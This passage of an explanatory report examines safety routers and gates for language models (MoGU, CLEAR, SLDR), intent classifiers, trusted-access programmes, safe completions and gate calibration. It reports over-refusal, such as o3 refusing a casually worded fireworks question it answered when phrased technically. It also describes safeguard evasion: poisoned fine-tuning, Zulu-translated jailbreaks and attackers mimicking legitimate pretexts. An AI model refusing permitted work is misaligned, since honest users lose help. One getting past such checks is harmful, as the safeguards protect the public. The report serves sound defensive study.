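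The adapter learned only from harmful prompts paired with safe replies, some of which redirected the user or gave general safety guidance instead of refusing. The gate learned from about 260,000 labelled prompts, with extra weight on disguised harmful ones and harmless ones that look dangerous. A second training term widened the gap between the scores for harmful and harmless prompts.

On Llama 3 8B, the share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 32.3% to 0.5%. An adapter that was always on got it down to zero but cost more elsewhere:

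| Llama 3 8B | Base model | Adapter always on | CLEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests that succeeded | 32.3% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| Harmless but dangerous-sounding requests refused | 2.8% | 6.4% | 4.8% |
| School maths problems solved | 75.1% | 66.7% | 73.5% |
| General knowledge questions answered correctly | 66.8% | 64.2% | 63.6% |

CLEAR's results were worse on Gemma 2 2B, a smaller model, where it refused 9.6% of the harmless but dangerous-sounding requests, more than twice as many as the always-on adapter.

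*SLDR* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) addresses an attack in which a customer pays a company to fine-tune a model and slips harmful examples into the training data. The tuned model does the customer's legitimate task well but is less likely to refuse requests. SLDR repairs this with an adapter on just two layers, which it switches on only for requests that look malicious.

To decide, SLDR compares the request's internal representation with those of N harmful and N harmless reference prompts. Cosine similarity, cos, measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. The score is the average difference:

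S(x) = (1/N) Σ [cos(x, harmfulᵢ) − cos(x, harmlessᵢ)]

The repaired model answers if S(x) is above 0, and the tuned model answers otherwise. For example, a request with an average similarity of 0.62 to the harmful prompts and 0.55 to the harmless ones (invented numbers) scores 0.62 − 0.55 = 0.07, so the adapter turns on. This is the ordinary gate formula applied to two versions that differ in only two layers.

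Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to classify the sentiment of short texts, with up to 20% harmful examples in the data. On average, 11.5% of the tuned model's answers to harmful prompts were unsafe, and SLDR reduced this to 0.08% with almost no change in task accuracy. To measure the switch's effect, they also left the adapter on for every input in a news classification task, which gave 72.7% accuracy and 0.1% unsafe answers. With the switch, accuracy was 84.3% and 0.3% of answers were unsafe.

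These conditions favour a switch because a request to classify a news story is very different from a request for a weapon. A chemistry tutor or security assistant would receive many more legitimate requests near the threshold.

### What blending solves

Two nearly identical requests can get entirely different versions if their scores fall on either side of a threshold. Under CLEAR, scores of 0.49 and 0.51 would lead to nearly identical networks. CLEAR also has no second model to switch to during a conversation, which removes one source of sudden changes in tone and personality.

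Blending makes the change in the network gradual, but the text can still change abruptly. A language model outputs one token at a time, not a mixture of several. If a small change in the blend changes the most likely opening from "Sure" to "I'm sorry", for example, the rest of the answer may be completely different.

A graded gate also spreads the harm from its uncertainty over more people than a switch does. CLEAR is identical to the base model when its gate score is exactly 0. On Gemma, the base model solved 46.5% of the maths problems, CLEAR 41.6% and the always-on adapter 38.2%, so CLEAR's gate must have let some of the adapter through on these problems. It recovered less than half of the accuracy lost with the always-on adapter. A switch leaves every request below its threshold untouched, which is why SLDR's model scored exactly 72.1% on the same maths test with and without the defence.

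The figures for the Qwen2.5 models suggest that many of CLEAR's scores don't fall near the ends of the scale, though how many is uncertain. On the 7-billion-parameter model, harmful prompts scored on average only 0.24 higher than harmless ones, and on the smallest model the difference was 0.09. Attacks still succeeded much less often on both models. This may be partly because the adapter itself affects harmful prompts more than harmless ones at a similar setting.

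A fair comparison would use the same classifier and the same adapter, once with the adapter's strength varying and once with it either on or off. CLEAR's experiments don't include one. *The Tokens Strike Back* (2026) makes the closest comparison, in diffusion language models, which write by repeatedly revising a whole passage instead of adding one word after another. Its strict gate turns steering away from unsafe content on or off at each position, while the softened version steers in proportion to the risk score. On one of the models, the strict gate tended to produce less unsafe text and do more damage to harmless text, but the differences were smaller than the variation between repeated runs, so they don't favour either design.

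Repeated checks can also reduce the harm from a wrong first verdict. *SafeRI* (2026) describes a switch for models that handle both images and text. As the model writes each token, the switch decides again whether the safety adapter should be on. Once on, the adapter stays on for several tokens. If the model is already refusing, the switch can stay off because the answer isn't becoming unsafe. CLEAR can't revise its verdict in this way, and MoGU has no further control after the fifth token.

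### What blending leaves unsolved

A router can misclassify a request whether it adjusts the model by degrees or switches between fixed options. When attackers translated harmful requests into Zulu, 61.5% of SLDR's answers were unsafe, only slightly below the 66.8% without any defence. Zhang and colleagues say the routing needs to work better on inputs unlike its reference prompts. MoGU had a similar failure with Dolphin, a model without safety training. It cut the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 91% to 3% on unseen prompts from the collection that supplied its training examples, but only from 93% to 66% on prompts from a different collection.

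As with response steering, the cautious version still has the dangerous knowledge. MoGU also requires the developer to train an adapter that accepts harmful requests, and anyone with a copy of the weights could set the router to always use that adapter. In SLDR, the model that the attacker corrupted answers any input the gate misses.

A model may fail to refuse a prompt even when its layers correctly register the prompt as harmful. In *SafeDepth*, Li and Harris (2026) studied models that skip some of their layers to save computation. They trained a probe on each layer to detect harmful prompts. At layer 16 of 32, the probe scored a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one about 95% of the time. Yet 62 of 200 harmful prompts registered as harmful at layer 20 and still got a harmful answer.

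Li and Harris then changed whether a single later layer ran, keeping everything else the same. When one prompt asked for a fake news report about a government disaster, the model refused with layer 21 running but wrote the report when that layer was skipped. Such reversals were uncommon. In the paired tests, skipping a layer turned six refusals into harmful answers and running a missing layer turned one harmful answer into a refusal, while 170 refusals stayed unchanged. The reversals still show that detecting harm and acting on it are partly separate steps. A MoGU router could therefore assign the right weights and the model could still give the wrong answer, so a good score for the router alone doesn't establish that the system is safe.

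Routers that read a network's internal state also depend on that network staying the same. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports experiments that trained the network further but left the classifier reading it unchanged. Training on safety data pushed the classifier's false-alarm rate further from its target than a matching amount of general training did. This may be because safety training moved harmless prompts towards the side that the classifier treats as harmful. The size of the effect is uncertain because each condition had only one training run. Still, a developer who makes a model safer may have to retune its gate afterwards.

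### Considered or incoherent?

Sometimes the user should get a partial answer, like those GPT-5.3-Codex learned to give to dual-use questions. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) describes one form, "partial compliance", as giving general information that nobody could act on directly, without an explicit refusal. To write a partial answer, a model has to work out which parts of the full answer are dangerous.

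There is little reason to expect MoGU to give partial answers at intermediate weights. One adapter learned to accept everything and the other to refuse everything. Neither saw an example of a partial answer, and averaging their outputs doesn't add that ability. If the adapters largely cancel, as in the worked example, the result may be the base model's usual answer. Otherwise, the first few words might mix acceptance and refusal, and the base model would then have to continue from those words.

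CLEAR's adapter has a better chance of withholding the right part of an answer when turned halfway, because some of its training replies offered guidance or an alternative. *MidPO* (Qi, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) also describes a design with a better chance, which mixes one expert trained to be safe with another trained to be helpful, instead of two extremes. It is still a guess that either design would work this way.

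The most direct evidence of what an in-between state looks like is a single example from Li and Harris, in which the model gave an incoherent reply. They took a harmless request for a tutorial on finding and repairing login vulnerabilities. At layer 16, they replaced the internal state at its last token with the state from a matching request about exploiting such vulnerabilities. The model replied "I am not capable of providing tutorials" and then outlined how to do the repairs. The reply was worded like a refusal but still carried out the harmless task. A random replacement of the same size did not have this effect. However, this was a transplant into one prompt, and a trained router might behave differently.

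Intermediate settings look more promising in experiments with steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal state to make refusal more likely. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that stronger steering produced more refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts. The gap between the two was widest at moderate strengths, so a moderate intervention can be the most selective. But this result concerns how many prompts the model refused, and a model that refuses the right prompts may still write poor partial answers.

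The papers on MoGU, MoGUv2, CLEAR and SLDR did not measure partial answers separately. CLEAR's over-refusal test counts any reply that doesn't begin with a standard refusal phrase as full compliance. Its test on harmful requests counts only clear and substantial harmful answers, so a vague one passes as safe. SLDR mainly measures whether another model labels the answer safe or unsafe. MoGU's list of refusal phrases doesn't include "I am not capable", so the contradictory reply about tutorials would probably have counted as an acceptance.

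The closest thing to a test of coherence is the clarity score that GPT-4 gave MoGU's answers to harmless instructions. The score barely changed on Llama 2 and Falcon, and fell from 4.60 to 4.44 on Vicuna. But most of those instructions were easy to classify, such as a question about actors who started on Broadway, so the router probably rarely produced intermediate weights, which should be more common on borderline requests.

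*ALTSTEER* (2026) uses a scoring method with a third class, partial refusal, for any mix of refusing and complying. This would be an improvement if the class didn't also include replies that call a question unsafe and then answer it. A useful experiment would run borderline requests with the router held at each of several fixed weights, and have people separate the answers that leave out the dangerous part from those that merely contradict themselves.

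## Whether intent can be read from a request

An intent gate's score can track the sender's purpose, or intent, which is what they mean to do with the answer. It can also track three other things: the request's topic; its consequence, meaning the harm the answer could do in the wrong hands; and the sender's identity, including what they are authorised to do.

A classifier can usually recognise a request's topic from the text and estimate the consequence of answering from a draft answer, but the text contains only clues to the sender's purpose and identity. For example, a question about how to grow a particular virus is about virology whoever asks it, and the consequence of answering depends on the virus and on how much practical detail the answer contains. The sender might want to make a live vaccine, since vaccine makers have to grow the pathogen they want to prevent, or might want to make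 a weapon. They might work for a vaccine company or only claim to.

People state their intent when they have no reason to hide it. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) lists "explicit intent", such as a user writing "think hard about this", among the signals that ChatGPT's router used to choose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model. Someone planning a cyberattack, unlike that user, has a strong reason to hide their intent.

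### The biology rule

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it described the classifiers as systems that "detect potential misuse". In biology and chemistry, they mostly detected the subject of a request, because Anthropic had set Fable to hand over most requests in either field.

Anthropic's earlier classifiers blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic said it no longer trusted that to be enough because it was worried about well-resourced groups seeking help with very risky research, and because its models had become better at real scientific work.

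Its main example was a task involving adeno-associated viruses, which carry gene therapies into cells. The models had to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. The test used unpublished candidates from the company Dyno Therapeutics, so the models are unlikely to have seen the answers in training. Anthropic hadn't trained its models for this task, but the Mythos-class models beat specialised protein models. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. But shell assembly is the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting, and predicting it well is not enough to design a pathogen.

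A gene therapist and a weapons designer could submit this prediction task in exactly the same words. A classifier that screens for harmful intent would detect none in the request, which is a good reason to classify by topic instead if the danger is real. It is hard for outsiders to judge how real the danger is. The *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a critique of Anthropic's chemical and biological risk assessment for the successor to Mythos 5, objects that the assessment relies largely on subjective evidence and that Anthropic disclosed no independent evaluation of it.

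In August, Anthropic narrowed the rule, which cut biology handovers by about 85% in its tests. Fable could now explain a lab result or a symptom, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the fallback model. The new rule sorts requests more finely by topic and consequence, but it still doesn't depend on the sender's purpose. Anthropic says this is because sophisticated attackers know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. If the classifier relied on stated purposes, an attacker could get an answer from Fable by inventing a convincing one.

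### Two senders, one message

Two people could send Fable the same message with different intentions: "Here is the software version on my company's server. Write a script that shows whether the flaw published last week works against it." One runs the server and wants to know how urgent the patch is. The other has no connection to the company and wants to break in. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) makes the same point with a shorter request, "find vulnerabilities in my code", which someone could send before fixing the code or attacking it.

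If the gate has only the text, it must get one of these senders wrong:

1. Both senders submit the same text, x.
2. The score g(x) depends only on x.
3. Both senders therefore get the same score and the same version of the model.
4. If the gate fires, the defender suffers a false alarm. If it doesn't, the intruder is a miss.

If two people send the same request with different intents, a better classifier still couldn't tell them apart, because its input doesn't include the information that distinguishes them. Adding randomness wouldn't solve this, since both people would have the same chance of getting each version of the model.

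A classifier can learn at most what share of the people who send a given request mean harm. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 in 200 do, and that a miss does 1,000 times as much damage as a false alarm. For every 200 senders, letting everyone through does 1,000 units of damage and rerouting everyone does 199. The operator should therefore reroute them all, although 199 are honest. If a miss did only 100 times as much damage as a false alarm, the operator should let them all through. The decision changes only because the estimate of damage changes, and in neither case has the classifier distinguished the honest senders from the dishonest one.

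The argument applies only to messages that both kinds of sender would write. Many malicious requests are cruder, and a text classifier can catch them. But once attackers learn that crude requests fail, they can copy a defender's wording.

Small changes in wording can already matter too much. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) gives an example from o3, an OpenAI model trained to refuse requests that seem harmful. Two prompts asked for the same electrical details for igniting pyrogen, a material common in fireworks, from a distance. o3 fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise but refused the one that began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance". Yuan and colleagues label the second prompt malicious, but neither sender mentions a harmful aim, and the prompts seem to differ mostly in tone. An attacker could therefore get the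 answer by sounding more technical, while a hobbyist who writes casually could be refused.

### More evidence than one message

A gate can consider the earlier conversation as well as the latest message. The user may have spent an hour configuring the server, or may have asked how to keep its owner from noticing them. Yuan and colleagues describe attackers who start with a respectable pretext, such as coursework or security research, and then push from general discussion towards quantities, materials or runnable code. A gate that reads the whole conversation might catch this shift.

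The argument still applies if x stands for a whole conversation, since two people can produce the same one. But a long history is harder to fake than a single sentence, because keeping up a false role through days of coding, with files and error messages that fit the story, takes work and leaves room for mistakes. History helps least when an honest defender opens a new chat to ask a single question.

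An account's history can also be evidence of intent. OpenAI scans GPT-5 conversations for attempts to create biological threats, uses automated systems and expert reviewers to find offenders, and tries to stop banned users from returning under other accounts. Years of ordinary security work on an account are probably better evidence of good intent than anything its owner could write in a prompt. But a new account has no such history, and a stolen account shows the history of its owner rather than of the person now using it.

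A more radical reply is that the sender's purpose matters less than the harm an answer could do. Nobody needs to know why someone wants an answer that could do little damage in anyone's hands. But if an answer could help kill thousands of people, a developer might reasonably withhold it from strangers even when nearly all of them are honest.

GPT-5's biology safeguards lean towards judging the answer rather than the intent behind the request. They have two tiers, like the Codex gate. The second, a reasoning model, checks whether the generated answer falls into the category of weaponisation, high-risk dual use or low-risk dual use. High-risk dual use means help that would make a real difference to someone designing, modifying or spreading a self-replicating biological agent. OpenAI acknowledges that this category can include work on vaccines. The second tier is supposed to catch high-risk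 dual-use answers regardless of who asked for them.

Judging consequence isn't easy either. On a deliberately hard test set, OpenAI's monitor caught 84% of the answers it should have caught, and 65% of its flags were correct. Many requests also fall in a middle ground where judging consequence can't replace judging purpose. The same exploit code helps a company when its own staff run it and harms the company when an intruder does, so its expected harm depends on p, the share of people asking for it who are intruders.

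### Checking the person

Trusted access gets around this by adding information that isn't in the text, namely who holds the account. OpenAI started its programme for security work in February 2026, and by May it had three levels. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) illustrates them with two requests about a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites.

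| Level | Intended use | "Create a proof of concept with the exploit" | Run the exploit on a named live server |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, default | General work | Blocked, or answered with safe alternatives such as a version scanner | No example given |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | Most defensive work | Wrote the exploit, a vulnerable test server and instructions | Declined, and offered a plan for checking systems the user owns |
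| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Authorised penetration testing and simulated attacks | No example given | Built the attack and tried it on a local test service |

OpenAI's models answer the same request differently depending on the account. OpenAI trained this first version of GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive rather than more skilled. Approved defenders at the middle access level can analyse malware, reverse-engineer compiled programs and check that a patch works. OpenAI still blocks them from using its models to steal credentials, deploy malware or attack other people's systems.

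The live-server example also shows that verifying someone's identity doesn't establish what they are authorised to attack. A verified penetration tester might have a contract to attack one company's server but no permission to attack the one next to it. GPT-5.5-Cyber's printed response includes no question about who owns the address. OpenAI writes that broader access will require more confidence about which systems people are targeting and whether they have permission. For now, OpenAI combines the permissive model with stricter verification and monitoring for misuse.

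Anthropic had two programmes for security work until October. Project Glasswing provided Mythos, and the Cyber Verification Program loosened the safeguards on Opus and Sonnet for vetted organisations (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*). Anthropic then introduced three tiers, all of which include Mythos 5.1 and the newest Opus and Sonnet models (Anthropic, *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026).

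A summary on the Korean forum PyTorchKR, *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), describes three tiers of access. Defense Access covers security monitoring, incident response and malware analysis, and individual researchers can apply. Red Team Access covers penetration testing and simulated attacks, and is open only to organisations. The highest tier is Specialized Access. Each higher tier has fewer blocks and stricter identity and security checks. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, vetted organisations can also get Mythos 5.2, the newest model in the line, through the verification programmes.

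Biologists have separate access programs. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet with looser biology safeguards. OpenAI's Life Science Research Special Access Program is for select institutions that have service agreements with the company. Under the plan in the GPT-5 system card, approved customers get detailed answers to dual-use questions, but OpenAI still blocks help with weapons.

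### Whom the programmes leave out

Some people with a good purpose can't get formal approval or don't seek it. A freelance penetration tester can't apply alone for Anthropic's Red Team Access. A biologist whose institution has no agreement with OpenAI is outside its programme, and OpenAI concedes that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. Someone who tests their own website once a year may not think it worth applying. For all of them, the classifier still has to judge intent from the text of the request and the account's history.

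Others may qualify but dislike the terms. Participants in Anthropic's programme have to let the company retain their data. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA : Anthropic étend son Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the bargain as closer surveillance in return for models without their filters. Defense Access users also have until December 15, 2026 to adopt a phishing-resistant login method and stop using API keys, the strings of characters that let software connect to an account. OpenAI has required similar login protection since June for individuals who use its most permissive cyber models. These demands are inconvenient but hard to avoid, because an approved account is worth stealing and checking someone's passport at approval doesn't show who is using the account months later.

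The programmes also give AI companies influence over other businesses. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that access to models is now a source of advantage in cybersecurity, alongside talent and data, and that the companies help decide which defenders get it. A security firm that fails the check may have to compete against one that passed.

Verifying a user's identity doesn't prove that their purpose is good. A reputable organisation can pass verification and still employ someone with a grudge, and OpenAI lists the security practices of trusted customers among GPT-5's remaining risks. Verification does let the operator trace misuse to a named person or organisation and withdraw their access, which may deter people whom no classifier would have caught.

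### Judging the answer instead

OpenAI's other approach is to train the model to limit what its answers contain, so that less depends on guessing why someone is asking. Yuan and colleagues call this method safe completions, and OpenAI used it for GPT-5.

The first stage of training teaches the model to choose among three kinds of response. It answers harmless requests directly. If a subject is restricted but not forbidden, it gives general guidance without operational detail. If even a partial answer would be unsafe, it declines, briefly explains why and suggests alternatives.

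The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and learns to produce more of the kind that earn high rewards. For each answer, one score, s, measures how well it complies with OpenAI's safety policy, and another, h, measures how helpful it is. Both run from 0 to 1, and the reward r is their product:

r = h · s

Here is how the reward might treat four answers to one dual-use question, with invented scores:

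| Answer | h | s | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete instructions | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Complete overview with one risky detail | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| General overview with safer alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The model receives the most reward for an answer that is both safe and useful. It receives none for complete instructions, which are unsafe, and little for a bare refusal, which is nearly useless. A clear refusal that points to a legitimate alternative also receives some reward, because indirect help counts.

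OpenAI changed its policy on illegal activity to suit the method. The old policy depended on whether the user was seeking instructions for wrongdoing. The new one depends on whether the answer would make harm materially easier, which OpenAI calls "meaningful facilitation". For example, the model may describe common methods of car theft in broad terms but may not coach someone through a theft. Intent still matters when the user states it. If a user writes that they want to blow up a building, the model should decline to give even general information that it would give to others.

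Yuan and colleagues tested safe completions on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, with four answers to each. They compared two models similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training, and also compared o3 with the reasoning version of GPT-5. In the first comparison, safe completions improved safety on dual-use prompts and kept it about the same on harmless and malicious ones, apart from a small decline on malicious prompts about illegal activity. GPT-5 was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones, but those two models differ in many ways besides their safety training.

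Human reviewers, who had not seen OpenAI's policy, compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal activity:

| | Refusal training | Safe completions |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair: answers rated safe | 87% | 90% |
| Controlled pair: judged more helpful | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5: answers rated safe | 85% | 90% |
| o3 and GPT-5: judged more helpful | 32% | 56% |

The gain in helpfulness is much larger than the gain in safety. Some of the helpfulness gain probably comes from better refusals. On the four-point scale that OpenAI's automatic grader used, a bare refusal scores 1, and safety advice that doesn't help with the task scores 2. The largest gain in the controlled pair, more than one point, was on malicious prompts, which a good model shouldn't comply with.

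Unsafe answers also became less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, the grader rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. The two models in the controlled pair were about equally safe on these prompts, and the one trained on safe completions scored roughly half a point higher for helpfulness.

The identical-message argument also applies to safe completions. Two people who send the same text still get the same kind of answer, but that answer can now be a compromise. The quality of the compromise depends on whether the useful part can be separated from the dangerous part. When GPT-5 received the fireworks question that o3 had answered in full, it withheld the numbers, pointed to safety standards and manufacturers' data, and offered a circuit template with the values left blank. That might satisfy a student, but o3's answer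 would have been more useful to a licensed technician.

It may be impossible to provide a safe version of an exploit that tests a patch, because what makes the exploit useful to a defender also makes it dangerous. This presumably explains why Astra completed so few proof-of-concept tasks under its standard safeguards, and why OpenAI has kept trusted access alongside safe completions. *ALTSTEER* takes a more conservative approach, keeping the boundary between answering and refusing but making the refusals more constructive.

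### Could one model do it all?

A developer could go further and remove the gate, so that one model reads the request, decides what a good answer contains and leaves out whatever it shouldn't provide. The best argument for this design is that the main model is likely to understand the request better than any other part of the system. A small classifier may notice only that a question mentions a toxin, while the main model can work out that the user is asking about a poisoned patient, or ask what the user is trying to do if that isn't clear. The main model can also give most of an answer and withhold the rest. A gate makes a coarser decision with less understanding, and when it is wrong, it often sends an expert with a hard question to a weaker model.

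The main argument against relying on this design is that, as with response steering, an attacker who persuades the model to comply gets any answer it can give. OpenAI doesn't rely on training alone for biology. When experienced testers with relevant doctorates wrote prompts meant to extract dangerous information, GPT-5's training kept its answers safe 92.1% of the time, compared with 82.9% for o3. Roughly one answer in thirteen was still unsafe. The UK AI Security Institute also found several jailbreaks that bypassed the model's refusals without making it any less capable.

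A separate check helps because the same trick may not work on both systems. If training fails on 7.9% of hard prompts, the monitor misses 16.2% of unsafe answers, and the failures are independent, unsafe answers to about 1.3% of hard prompts (0.079 × 0.162) would get through. That estimate is optimistic, since OpenAI measured the two rates on different test sets and an attacker will look for prompts that defeat both. One of the institute's jailbreaks got past every layer, and OpenAI was still patching it when it published the system card. In another exercise, 19 testers spent about 380 hours and reported 46 possible jailbreaks. Three produced information that OpenAI considered practically useful for a weapon, and its monitor would have blocked all three.

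This is good evidence for an independent check, but the check in question reads the answer and blocks it if necessary. It doesn't need to infer the sender's purpose or hand the request to another model. Rerouting adds a fallback model too weak to write the dangerous answer. That model is also too weak to give an honest specialist the full answer, however well they explain themselves.

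## Calibration and the cost of false alarms

When an honest defender and an intruder send identical text, the best a gate can do is estimate what share of such senders mean harm. A gate is calibrated if its estimates match what actually happens. Among all the requests to which it gives a probability p of harm, a fraction p turn out to be harmful:

P(harmful | g(x) = p) = p

For example, if a calibrated gate gives 10,000 requests a score of 0.002, about 20 of them are harmful.

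Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct, is a poor measure of a gate when harm is rare. If 100 in every million sessions are malicious, a gate that never fires is 99.99% accurate but catches nothing. Calibration isn't enough either. A gate that gives every session a score of 0.0001 is perfectly calibrated here and just as useless. A gate also needs discrimination, which means giving malicious sessions higher scores than harmless ones.

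A gate can separate harmful requests from harmless ones perfectly even if its scores are badly calibrated. If it gave every harmful request a score of 0.6 and every harmless one 0.5, a threshold between the two would produce no mistakes, although neither score would be the right probability. Real gates don't separate requests so cleanly, so the operator has to decide how many false alarms to accept for each attack stopped. If the scores are calibrated, the operator can set the threshold based on how bad a missed attack is relative to a false alarm alone.

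### The threshold rule

Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, C the cost of downgrading a harmless request, and L the loss averted by catching a harmful one. Rerouting the request has an expected cost of (1 − p) · C, because the downgrade is a waste if the request was harmless. Letting it through has an expected cost of p · L. The gate should therefore reroute when

p · L > (1 − p) · C

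which rearranges to

p > C / (C + L)

If C is 1 and L is 999, the threshold is 1/1,000, or 0.1%. The gate should then reroute a request with a 99.8% chance of being harmless, because its 0.2% chance of being harmful is twice the threshold. Doubling C roughly doubles the threshold, and making L ten times larger cuts it to about a tenth.

L is the extra damage an attacker could do with the main model's answer, beyond what they could do with the fallback model or another developer's model. Anthropic found that even Claude Haiku 4.5 could write the exploit in Amazon's report, so L was close to zero for that request.

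C also varies with the request. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Opus 5 scored 61 points on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which combines nine evaluations, and Fable 5 scored 60 with its fallback in place. Someone whose question about a rash goes to Opus 5 probably loses little beyond a moment's irritation. A chemist designing a molecule loses more, because Opus 5 is less capable at such work, which is why Anthropic chose it as the fallback there. A single threshold for every subject would therefore be too strict for some users and too lax for others.

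### A million sessions

Suppose that 100 of a million sessions are malicious, and that the gate catches 95% of those and fires on 4% of the rest:

| | Malicious | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerouted | 95 | 39,996 | 40,091 |
| Let through | 5 | 959,904 | 959,909 |

Only 95 of the 40,091 rerouted sessions, or 0.24%, are malicious. The gate reroutes 421 harmless sessions for each malicious one, even though its error rates seem low, because the base rate (the share of all sessions that are malicious) is very small. When the gate reroutes a session, the odds that the session is malicious rise by a factor of about 24, the ratio of the detection rate to the false alarm rate (0.95/0.04). This raises the odds from 1 to 9,999 to only 1 to 421.

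The gate can still be worth having. With C = 1 and L = 999, it causes a loss of 39,996 to harmless users and averts a loss of 95 × 999 = 94,905. The average rerouted session has a 0.24% chance of being malicious, which is above the 0.1% threshold.

The trouble is that this average covers very different sessions. Suppose the gate's scores split them like this:

| Rerouted sessions | Number | Malicious | Share malicious | Loss averted | Cost to harmless users |
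|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More suspicious | 10,091 | 85 | 0.84% | 84,915 | 10,006 |
| Less suspicious | 30,000 | 10 | 0.03% | 9,990 | 29,990 |

The less suspicious group fails the rule. Rerouting it does three times as much harm as it prevents, but the total is still positive because of the other group. If the operator raised the threshold to let those 30,000 sessions through, the gate would miss 15 attacks instead of 5, but its net benefit would rise from 54,909 to 74,909. Good overall results therefore don't show that the threshold is in the right place. The operator also needs to know how often requests just above the threshold are harmful.

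The result also depends on the base rate of malicious sessions, which nobody knows well, partly because missed ones tend to go unnoticed. With these costs and error rates, the gate breaks even at about 42 malicious sessions per million. At 10 per million, the gate would cost about 40,000 and avert a loss of about 9,500.

### From raw scores to probabilities

The 0.1% threshold may not be on the same scale as the 0.5 in the opening example of the web-server exploit, so it isn't necessarily far stricter. Developers usually train a classifier on data with a much higher proportion of harmful examples than real traffic. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 says that to train its cyber classifiers, the company started with a set of harmful cyber exchanges, altered them to resemble the jailbreaks it worried about most, and repeatedly added attacks that automated red-teamers had generated.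 This is a sensible way to teach a classifier to recognize attacks, but it doesn't teach the classifier how rare attacks are in real traffic.

Suppose half of the training examples were harmful, and the classifier is calibrated on that mixture. A score of s then corresponds to real odds of

s / (1 − s) × 1/9,999

if 1 in 10,000 real requests is harmful. A score of 0.8 gives odds of 4 to 9,999, or about 1 in 2,500. To apply the 0.1% rule, the operator would have to set the threshold at a raw score of about 0.91. This correction assumes that real attacks resemble the ones in the training data, and they may not.

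Checking calibration directly is hard because harmful requests are so rare. If reviewers read 1,000 requests that scored near the threshold and found none that were harmful, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.3%, three times the threshold in the example. The usual summary measure doesn't help much. It groups requests by score and averages the gaps between the stated and actual frequency of harm in each group. A gate that gave every request a score of zero would have an average gap of only 0.01 percentage points, even though it would never flag a harmful request.

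The system card reports error rates for Fable 5.1's gate but not its calibration. The gate's classifiers flagged essentially every example in Anthropic's test of harmful cyber requests. To measure false alarms, Anthropic sampled cyber-related traffic from two Opus models, had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions, and measured how many of those the gate would block. These tests are useful for checking where Anthropic has set the threshold for blocking, but they don't show whether a request just over it has a 1% or a 0.001% chance of being harmful. The labels also come from a model that applied Anthropic's policy without knowing what the person went on to do, so a gate could match them perfectly and still estimate harm poorly.

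### Where calibration breaks down

A gate can be calibrated over all its users and still be badly wrong about some of them. Suppose 10,000 requests receive a score of 0.002, or 0.2%, and 20 are harmful, so the score is exactly right overall. Professional defenders sent 8,000 of the requests, of which 2 were harmful (0.025%), and other people sent 2,000, of which 18 were harmful (0.9%). Under the 0.1% rule, the gate should let the defenders through and reroute everyone else, but it reroutes both groups because it gives them the same score. Better calibration of the overall score can't fix this. The gate needs information about which group the sender belongs to, which trusted access provides.

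A classifier's errors can also vary with the user's language. SLDR's gate, for example, must have scored harmful requests in Zulu too low. The opposite error, scoring harmless requests too high, would affect honest speakers of a language or dialect that the classifier had rarely seen in harmless use.

Pooled figures can hide such errors. Anthropic tested how often Fable 5.1 itself, with the gate off, refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects in seven languages. The rate was 0% through the API and 0.34% with the instructions that the Claude app adds. If the prompts were split equally among the languages and all the refusals were in one, the rate in that language would be 2.4%. There is no sign that this happened, and these were the model's refusals rather than the gate's, but a worldwide average for a gate could hide the same kind of concentration.

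Wording causes a subtler error. If attackers write differently from other people, wording is legitimate evidence, and a calibrated gate may give two versions of the same question different scores. That evidence loses its value once attackers notice and change their style, but honest people who write like the earlier attackers still set off the gate. The o3 model gave opposite answers to two questions about igniting fireworks, which shows how large the effect of tone can be.

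All these errors matter most for ambiguous requests. A small error in the score of a recipe request or a plain demand for ransomware doesn't affect the outcome, because both score far from the threshold, but dual-use requests often score close to it. On the smallest Qwen2.5 model, CLEAR's average scores for harmful and harmless prompts were so close that a shift of a few hundredths could change how CLEAR treated many of them.

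Calibration also has to be redone when the main model changes, even if the policy and the users stay the same. Fable 5.1's gate relies on a probe, and further training of a model can shift the probe's false-alarm rate even when the probe itself is unchanged.

### When two detectors fire

A gate with several detectors needs a rule for requests that trigger more than one. The question about quantum tunnelling went to a mathematics model even though it scored higher for science. This is an example of what Liu and colleagues call a "calibration conflict", in which a classifier activates two categories that the author meant to be separate.

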